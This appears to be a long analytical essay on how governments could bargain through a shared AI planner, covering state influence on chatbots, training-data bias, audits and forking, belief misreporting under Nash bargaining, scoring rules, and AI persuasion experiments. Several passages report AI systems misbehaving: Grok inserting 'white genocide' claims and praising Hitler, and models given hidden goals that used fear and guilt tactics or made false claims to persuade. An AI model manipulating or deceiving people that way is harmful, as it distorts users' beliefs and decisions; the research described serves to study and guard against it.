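In September 2026 the US government launched America.gov, a chatbot that answers questions about federal services using Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. At first its answers contradicted President Trump on who won the 2020 election. Weissert and colleagues (2026), in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*, report that the answers began to change while the president was speaking at the launch. The site then replied that it couldn't answer political questions, such as whether Congress had impeached him. The next day its answers still contradicted his claim that inflation under Joe Biden was the worst ever, according to The Straits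 Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026).

*Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the chatbot refused to answer Lotz one morning but answered a colleague in Arkansas, and that the refusals later stopped. Somebody may have changed the chatbot's instructions, but David Nesting, a former government technology official, told Lotz that there could be harmless reasons. The question might be on the edge of what the chatbot treats as political, the two underlying models might respond differently, or the site might be repeating stored answers. The agency that runs the chatbot did not immediately answer questions about its guardrails, and the White House said only that it would keep updating the site to provide accurate information. Two governments that used such a system to settle their disputes would be equally unable to tell whether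 its answers changed because of a political decision or a software quirk.

Companies have the same power. In May 2025 Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and promised to publish the instructions from then on. In July Grok posted praise of Hitler, which xAI traced to a software update that had brought back old instructions. Publishing the official instructions helps outsiders only if the running system uses those instructions and no others.

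Some governments set the rules openly. China's 2023 regulations require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". In September 2025 a US government testing centre reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek echoed four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as American models did. China could reasonably dispute the comparison, since a rival government chose which narratives to test. In July 2025 Trump, saying that ideological bias makes AI less accurate, ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that the government judges to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral.

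Governments can also influence a model without instructing its developer. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, compared answers across languages and found that models were more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom. Because this was only a correlation, they also studied China in detail. They found state-scripted news in training data, and showed that training an open model on more of it made the model's answers about China's leaders and institutions more positive. They found no evidence that governments had intended to influence chatbots, but note that governments now have more reason to try. Their audits date from 2023 and 2024. Newer models that the team tested later completed phrases from state media at substantially higher rates, which suggests that state media is still entering training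 data.

ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that Meta's Oversight Board, a partly independent body that reviews the company's decisions, tested ten commercial models in English. The board asked for political criticism, such as pamphlets and limericks, as a user in Australia might. The models were much more likely to criticise authorities in countries such as Japan and Britain than in China or Saudi Arabia, where such criticism is illegal. The board couldn't determine why, but suggested that the training data might have a hidden bias or that companies might be weighing their legal risks.

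These findings matter for a formal world model because language models would draft it. A language model that has absorbed one government's account of a border dispute could write that account into the world model without being asked. The account would be easier to challenge there than in a chatbot, because it would be in a particular line that a reviewer can find.

### Testing the remedies

Publishing the model's code would let B see the parameters, the definitions and the log of corrections. It would help B less in noticing that the river is missing, because nothing in the code shows where a river should be. B would also need to know that the solver is running the published version. Ammann's 2026 thesis lists this link between a proof and the running system as an open problem.

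Rival audits are better at finding missing variables, because B's hydrologists know the river and have a motive to check that the model includes it. Ammann expects trust to depend more on specifications and assumptions as AI systems produce more of the proofs, and her programme is funding tools that help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples. But a rival looks for omissions that hurt its own side. If the river runs through a poor region of A whose people have no delegate, neither government has much reason to mention it. Kolly and Segerie leave open who the stakeholders would be, and whether they would include religions or future generations as well as countries.

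Audits also lose value if both governments rely on the same commercial AI to interpret the model. Wang and colleagues warn that components sharing data and internal representations can fail together, so a second audit by the same system may add little.

**A right to fork** lets a party copy the model, change it and run the solver again. B could add the river to its copy and show that Q wins. It could also write in its preferred definition of harm and see which plans would become illegal. Ammann wants the programme's software to support this. It would keep every branch, including abandoned ones, and when two versions conflict it would identify the constraint they violate instead of just listing the lines that differ.

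B needs enough computing power to search for plans again with a fork, and poorer stakeholders may need public funding for this. A fork also cannot affect the decision until the parties agree on what happens when it leads to a different plan. They could postpone the vote whenever a fork fits the evidence as well as the official model does. B could abuse this rule to delay the vote, much as a party can block a treaty by adding a pessimistic model to a credal set. A time limit on each postponement would reduce the problem.

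**Sensitivity tests** show which disputed number decides the bargain. Suppose B has added the river, the official model gives it a 10% chance of drying out, and other estimates go as high as 90%. If $r$ is that chance, P is worth $8 - 6r$ to B. If the solver has to choose one plan outright, P wins when

$$10\,(8 - 6r) > 49$$

so P wins if $r$ is below about 52%. The governments may also disagree about how much electricity P would bring A, with estimates from 9 to 11 in place of the official 10. At the official 10% chance of drying out, P wins across that whole range. The auditors should therefore start with the river.

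Changing one number at a time can miss combinations that change which plan wins. If A's benefit is 9 and the river's chance stays at 10%, P wins with a product of about 67. If A's benefit is 10 and the chance is 45%, P still wins with 53. With both changes, P's product falls to 47.7 and Q wins. Andrea Saltelli and Paola Annoni showed in 2010 that, with ten uncertain numbers, changing one at a time never leaves a region that holds about a quarter of one percent of the possible combinations. A good test therefore varies many numbers together.

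The parties can use the same test on thresholds and definitions by running the solver with each candidate and comparing the results. But someone has to choose the ranges, and if A gets the river's range narrowed to between 10% and 30%, the test won't reveal a problem. The test also can't vary a river that is missing from the model.

Run-time checks on a launched plan work best on physical parameters. A rain gauge, for example, will soon show that a rainfall figure is wrong. The checks can miss effects on the river if the model predicts nothing about it and nobody has put a sensor there. They also can't reveal a bad definition of harm, because a plan can do exactly what the model predicts while people suffer in a way the definition ignores.

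The check is most useful when there is still time to act. A self-driving car, for example, can switch to its backup system and pull over. If the check detects a problem only after A has filled the reservoir, B has better evidence for a compensation claim but may not get the river's flow back.

### Where there is less to control

A government would gain little by tampering with the parts of a model that its rivals can easily check by measurement. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that today's best physical theories are completely accurate within certain domains, so two governments modelling a dam wall should not need to bargain about gravity. But physics alone doesn't settle whether a molecule is toxic. That also depends on facts about human cells, which scientists have to find out from data, and Douglas's problem arises again there.

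Some safety properties need very little modelling of the outside world. Dalrymple and colleagues mention computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials and AI chips that work only in permitted places. Two governments could agree to restrict where chips operate without sharing a forecast of each other's economies. They would still have to agree on the permitted places, but they could argue about those openly.

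Short plans also limit the damage a bad model can do, because the chance of a modelling error grows with every step. Whereas davidad's original post allowed for decades, Kolly and Segerie suggest that the top-level policy might run for about a week and the narrow agents under it for about a minute. The stakeholders could then delete a policy, correct the model and start again.

With weekly plans for a power grid, a government that lost out because the model omitted a variable could have it added before the next round. It could also compare many past forecasts with what happened, which makes it harder for anyone to keep a convenient number in the model for long. Plan P is different because its main effect is hard to reverse. Even if the approval lasts only a week, A may have diverted the river by then.

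## Misreported and manipulated beliefs

If the solver scores plans for B using B's own beliefs, B doesn't have to convince A's reviewers that the river exists. But B can then gain by stating beliefs it doesn't hold, and A can gain by changing what B believes.

### A profitable lie about the cake

Suppose Alice still gives a red reading a 90% chance, but Bob now thinks red and green are equally likely. As before, a whole cake is worth 30, half is worth 20, and no deal means no cake. Nash bargaining therefore picks the plan with the highest product of expected utilities.

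Alice thinks a green reading is unlikely. Giving up her half after green costs her only 0.1 × 20 = 2 by her own beliefs, while Bob gains 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the solver gives him the whole cake after green. After red, giving Alice the whole cake instead of half would gain her 9 and cost Bob 10, so the solver does it only some of the time. If $a$ is the chance that it does, the product is

$$(18 + 9a)(25 - 10a)$$

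which is highest when $a$ is 25%. Alice then expects 20.25 and Bob expects 22.5.

Now suppose Bob says that the chance of red is 60%. The solver calculates his expected utility as $24 - 12a$, and the product $(18 + 9a)(24 - 12a)$ is highest when $a$ is zero. The robot therefore always splits the cake after red and still gives Bob all of it after green. Since Bob really thinks the colours are equally likely, he expects half of 20 plus half of 30, which is 25. Alice's expectation falls to 18.

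| Bob's stated chance of red | After red | After green | Alice expects | Bob expects, by his real 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Alice gets it all 62.5% of the time, otherwise split | all to Bob | 23.6 | 18.8 |
| 50% (honest) | Alice gets it all 25% of the time, otherwise split | all to Bob | 20.25 | 22.5 |
| 60% | always split | all to Bob | 18 | 25 |
| 80% | always split | always split | 20 | 20 |

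If Bob overstates the chance of red, his half of the cake after red looks more valuable to him than it is, so the solver stops taking it away. Any figure from 60% to 75% works equally well. Above 75%, cake after green appears to be worth so little to him that the solver starts splitting that too. Alice cannot gain from a similar lie while Bob is honest, because any figure above 80% produces the same plan and a lower one leaves her with 20 or less.

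Critch lists this problem, under the name of incentive compatibility, among the questions his theorem leaves open. He suspects that owners may misstate their beliefs to exaggerate how much the machine's decisions affect them, as Bob does. His theorem avoids the problem by assuming that the owners know each other's beliefs. Under that assumption, Alice would know that Bob was lying, but she would have trouble proving it, because a thousand camera readings could show that 60% was wrong but not that Bob never believed it.

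Critch's other example is a stakeholder who overstates what it would get without a deal. If two governments are dividing ten units and each truthfully reports that it expects 4 from an arms race, each gets 5. If one claims to expect 5 instead, its share rises to 5.5, and each further unit it claims adds another half unit. If both claim 6, the talks fail, although both would have done better by reporting honestly. A deal also hides the lie, because the arms race never takes place.

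### Paying for honest forecasts

In statistics, a standard way to get honest probabilities from an expert is to use a *scoring rule*, which sets the expert's payment after the event according to the probability they gave to what happened. The rule is *proper* if experts maximize their expected payment by stating their real beliefs, and *strictly proper* if every other statement gives a lower expected payment.

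Suppose the robot fines Bob 100 times the square of the gap between his forecast and the result, counting red as 1 and green as 0. If he says 50%, which is what he believes, the fine is 25 whichever colour appears. If he says 60%, the fine is 16 after red and 36 after green, so he expects to pay 26 on average. Honesty lowers his expected fine by 1, so the rule works if the fine is all he cares about. But saying 60% also brings him 2.5 more in expected cake, which outweighs the larger fine, so he lies.

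A larger fine doesn't solve the problem. With a multiplier of 1,000, saying 60% would add 10 to Bob's expected fine, so he wouldn't say it. But saying 51% would add only 0.1 and gain him about 0.3 in cake. The fine grows with the square of the lie's size, while the gain grows roughly in proportion to it, so a small enough lie always benefits him.

Critch's shifting weights contain a scoring rule. The machine multiplies each owner's weight by the probability that the owner gave to the latest reading. The logarithm of that factor is the logarithmic score, which is strictly proper, so an owner who wanted only to maximise the expected logarithm of their later weight would report honestly. But Bob wants cake, not a higher expected log weight, and his report also affects the starting weight that the bargain gives him.

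*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) studies forecasters who have a stake in the decision their forecast informs. In its example, a mayor asks the local weather forecaster whether to hold a ceremony in the park or rent a banquet hall, and the forecaster is related to the hall's owner. Boutilier proposes a *compensation rule*, in which the mayor sets payments so that the payment plus the forecaster's private benefit from the decision adds up to a proper score. The forecaster then can't expect to gain by overstating the chance of rain.

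To set the payments, the mayor has to know how much the forecaster would benefit. Boutilier proves that if she knows this only roughly, she can limit the size of the lie and the damage to her decision, but generally can't guarantee honesty. This is a serious difficulty for a bargaining solver, because it usually learns Bob's utilities from Bob. A compensation rule for governments would also need a payment large enough to matter compared with control of a powerful AI, and someone able to collect it from a government that had forecast badly.

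### Rules that nobody can game

Economists have also studied *strategyproof* decision rules, which give nobody a reason to lie about their beliefs or tastes. In *Strategyproof Choice of Acts*, Bahel and Sprumont (2017) found all the strategyproof rules that never choose an outcome when everybody prefers another one. Their theorem applies when there are at least three possible outcomes and the rule must work for any tastes people might have.

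Under every strategyproof rule of this kind, each possible event leads to somebody's favourite outcome, so the rule can never choose a compromise. In one example, the first person values three outcomes at 1, 0.99 and 0, and the second values them at 0, 0.99 and 1. The middle outcome is nearly perfect for both, but no such rule can pick it.

Beliefs can still help decide who gets their way in which event. One permitted rule gives Bob the choice after red and Alice the choice after green, but swaps them if Alice says red is likelier and Bob says green is. If Alice is 90% sure of red and Bob is 90% sure of green, they swap and get the cake bet they both wanted, and neither can gain by lying. But if both think the colours are equally likely, each expects 15 from this rule, compared with 20 from splitting the cake.

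A robot that always split the cake would also be immune to lies. The theorem doesn't apply to it because everybody knows in advance that Alice and Bob both want cake, whereas a solver for governments can't take their tastes as known. The published version, *Strategyproof Choice of Social Acts* (Bahel and Sprumont, 2020), adds a restriction for cases where some outcomes are possible in one event but not in another. Beliefs can then affect only the division of events that have the same possible outcomes. If a dry summer rules out some ways of sharing the reservoir, the rule can't use Ana's and Ben's disagreement about the chance of drought to decide who controls it in a dry summer and who controls it in a wet one.

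These rules also give special roles to particular people. In *Anonymous and Strategy-Proof Voting under Subjective Expected Utility Preferences*, Bahel (2024) looked for strategyproof rules that treat everybody alike. An earlier result with Sprumont implies that no such rule always chooses a plan when it is everybody's favourite. Bahel therefore weakened that requirement and found that the surviving rules choose between at most two fixed outcomes in each event. For example, ten friends planning a reunion could vote between the beach and an amusement park for both sunny and cloudy days, and if the vote is close, vote again on which place to visit in which weather. Somebody still has to choose the two options, which would give them a large share of the power in a bargain between governments.

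Nash bargaining can find compromises because its outcome depends on everything the parties report, but this also lets them manipulate it. Trading evidence, as Critch suggested, may be safer than trading probabilities. Ana can have her own expert check the measurements in Ben's hydrology report, but she cannot check whether he really believes the 50% probability he states.

### Changing what a stakeholder believes

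Honest stakeholders are vulnerable too, because somebody else may have shaped their beliefs. Suppose Alice's friends persuade Bob that the chance of red is 40%, and he reports this sincerely. Then, as in the table's first row, Alice's expectation rises from 20.25 to 23.6, while Bob gets a plan he would have valued at 18.8 before the conversation. His taste for cake hasn't changed, but he signs willingly because his new beliefs lead him to value the plan at 21.

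Recent experiments suggest that one conversation with an AI can shift a person's beliefs by ten points out of 100. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief in the theory by 13.6 points when told to argue for it, and lowered it by 12.1 when told to argue against it. The standard version had similar effects. These are beliefs about facts, the kind a bargaining solver would take from each side.

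Most of the other large experiments measured opinions about policies, which mix beliefs with values. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. On average, the models moved opinions by 9.4 points. One month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

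*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 participants. The human persuaders included world champion debaters and professional canvassers, and the best could win £1,000. AI moved opinions by about 14 points. The elite debaters moved them by 8.3 points, and by 9.7 after eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them. In a follow-up five to ten months later, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect.

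The models persuaded people mostly by supplying information. In the 2025 experiments, researchers randomly assigned persuasion strategies to the models. Models told to supply facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models simply told to persuade. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than one point. Across all the models, 81% of claims were accurate, but the instruction to supply facts made some of the most persuasive models less accurate. One version of GPT-4o had 62% of its claims accurate under that instruction, compared with 78% under others.

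The 2026 experiments support the same conclusion. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' typing speed and message length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at spotting falsehoods. The share of false claims they heard had almost no relation to whether they thought their partner had lied.

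Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested manipulation directly with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal and told some copies to use tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. In conversations about public policy, those copies used such tactics in 30% of their replies, compared with 9% for copies that had only the goal. Both persuaded people more than printed information did, but the copies told to use the tactics were no more persuasive than the others. In finance and health, they did better on some measures.

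Still, the experiments don't clearly separate information from manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues count misrepresenting information to bypass someone's reasoning as manipulation, so deliberately sending someone a stream of false claims would qualify. True facts can also mislead. When Costello and colleagues told the model to use only accurate arguments, its ability to promote conspiracy theories fell by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model refused to argue for the conspiracy theory. In the others, it could still choose suggestive facts and leave out their context.

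Information also seems better at changing opinions than at changing what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), how much people felt they had learned predicted how far their attitudes moved, but not whether they acted, for example by signing a petition. This limits a persuader's influence over the final vote on a plan more than their influence over the probabilities stakeholders report.

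These effects can still distort a bargain even though they fade. Critch's machine keeps using the beliefs people held when they signed, so a false belief only has to last until the signing to affect the plan.

Governments would probably be harder to persuade than these participants, who were online volunteers in short chats with nobody arguing the other side. AI's advantage over human persuaders was also smaller among people who already knew more about the issue. Corrections work, at least when they come quickly. After the model in Costello and colleagues' first experiment rebutted its own false claims, belief in the conspiracy theory fell to 5.8 points below its starting level. Negotiators could require a period for rebuttals before anyone reports a probability, and could limit the length and speed of messages that AI systems send to the other side's officials.

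Neither rule would help much if the company that supplies both sides' AI did the persuading. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI developers could favor one side in a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, suggest a benign use of a similar power, in which a mediator could improve outcomes by choosing what to reveal to stakeholders and so guiding their beliefs. But a mediator who preferred one plan could use the same method to make that plan win.

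### Losing influence for lack of information

Even if nobody lies or manipulates anyone, own-belief scoring can give more power to the stakeholder who knows more. Suppose governments A and B start with equal weights and have equally strong interests in a shared AI that manages food supplies. Each month the AI receives satellite images, and later a report that the harvest was good or bad. A's scientists can predict the report from the images with 80% accuracy. B has no such scientists and doesn't trust A's, so it always puts the chance of a good harvest at 50%, which is the correct long-run average.

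Each time A is right, the ratio of its weight to B's is multiplied by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and each time A is wrong, by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. After a year of reports, A's weight would typically be about ten times B's, although B's people need food as much as they did at the start. The machine also uses B's model to judge what is good for them, so it ignores the images when it plans for B.

One reply is that B agreed to these terms and even expected to benefit from them, because it believed that A's readings were worthless and that A would therefore lose weight over time. Without that expectation B might have refused to join, and an arms race could have been worse for both. Critch accepts a trade-off here between cooperation and fairness. He told Filan that he would want fairness as a constraint on the bargain but didn't know where the right balance lay.

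Filan defended trades between people with unequal information. Stock markets allow such trades and have proved stable, and someone who knows little about companies can still do reasonably well by buying a fund that holds the whole market. He also doubted that every trade could be fully informed, since some knowledge comes from a lifetime of experience and is hard to pass on.

Critch disagreed that everybody is content with the stock market, citing the Occupy Wall Street protests, and said that nobody becomes a billionaire by buying index funds. He could imagine people someday having a right to informed trade, as they now have a right to education, though providing the information would take a lot of work. He agreed with Filan that an AI that rewarded people for knowing things would also reward insider trading and fooling others, which would give A a reason to keep B ignorant.

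B does have a strategy similar to buying an index fund. If it reports an even mixture of its own model and A's, its weight relative to A's can never fall below half its starting value. But B has to know A's model to do this, and unless it thinks that model has a 50% chance of being right, it also has to misreport its beliefs. The lie that benefited Bob likewise moved his figure towards Alice's.

Consent carries most weight when the parties have seen the same evidence, understand how they could lose influence, and can leave later without ruin. B has not seen the same evidence as A, and may not understand how it could lose influence. The officials who signed may also have left office by the time the weights shift, and the citizens who depend on the food supply never agreed to a bet on satellite images. A could partly answer the objection by teaching B's scientists to read the images before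 the signing. Critch suggested that the better-informed side might receive a small benefit for sharing what it knows, or might sell it. B would lose far less by making a modest payment of this kind than by giving up nine-tenths of its influence.
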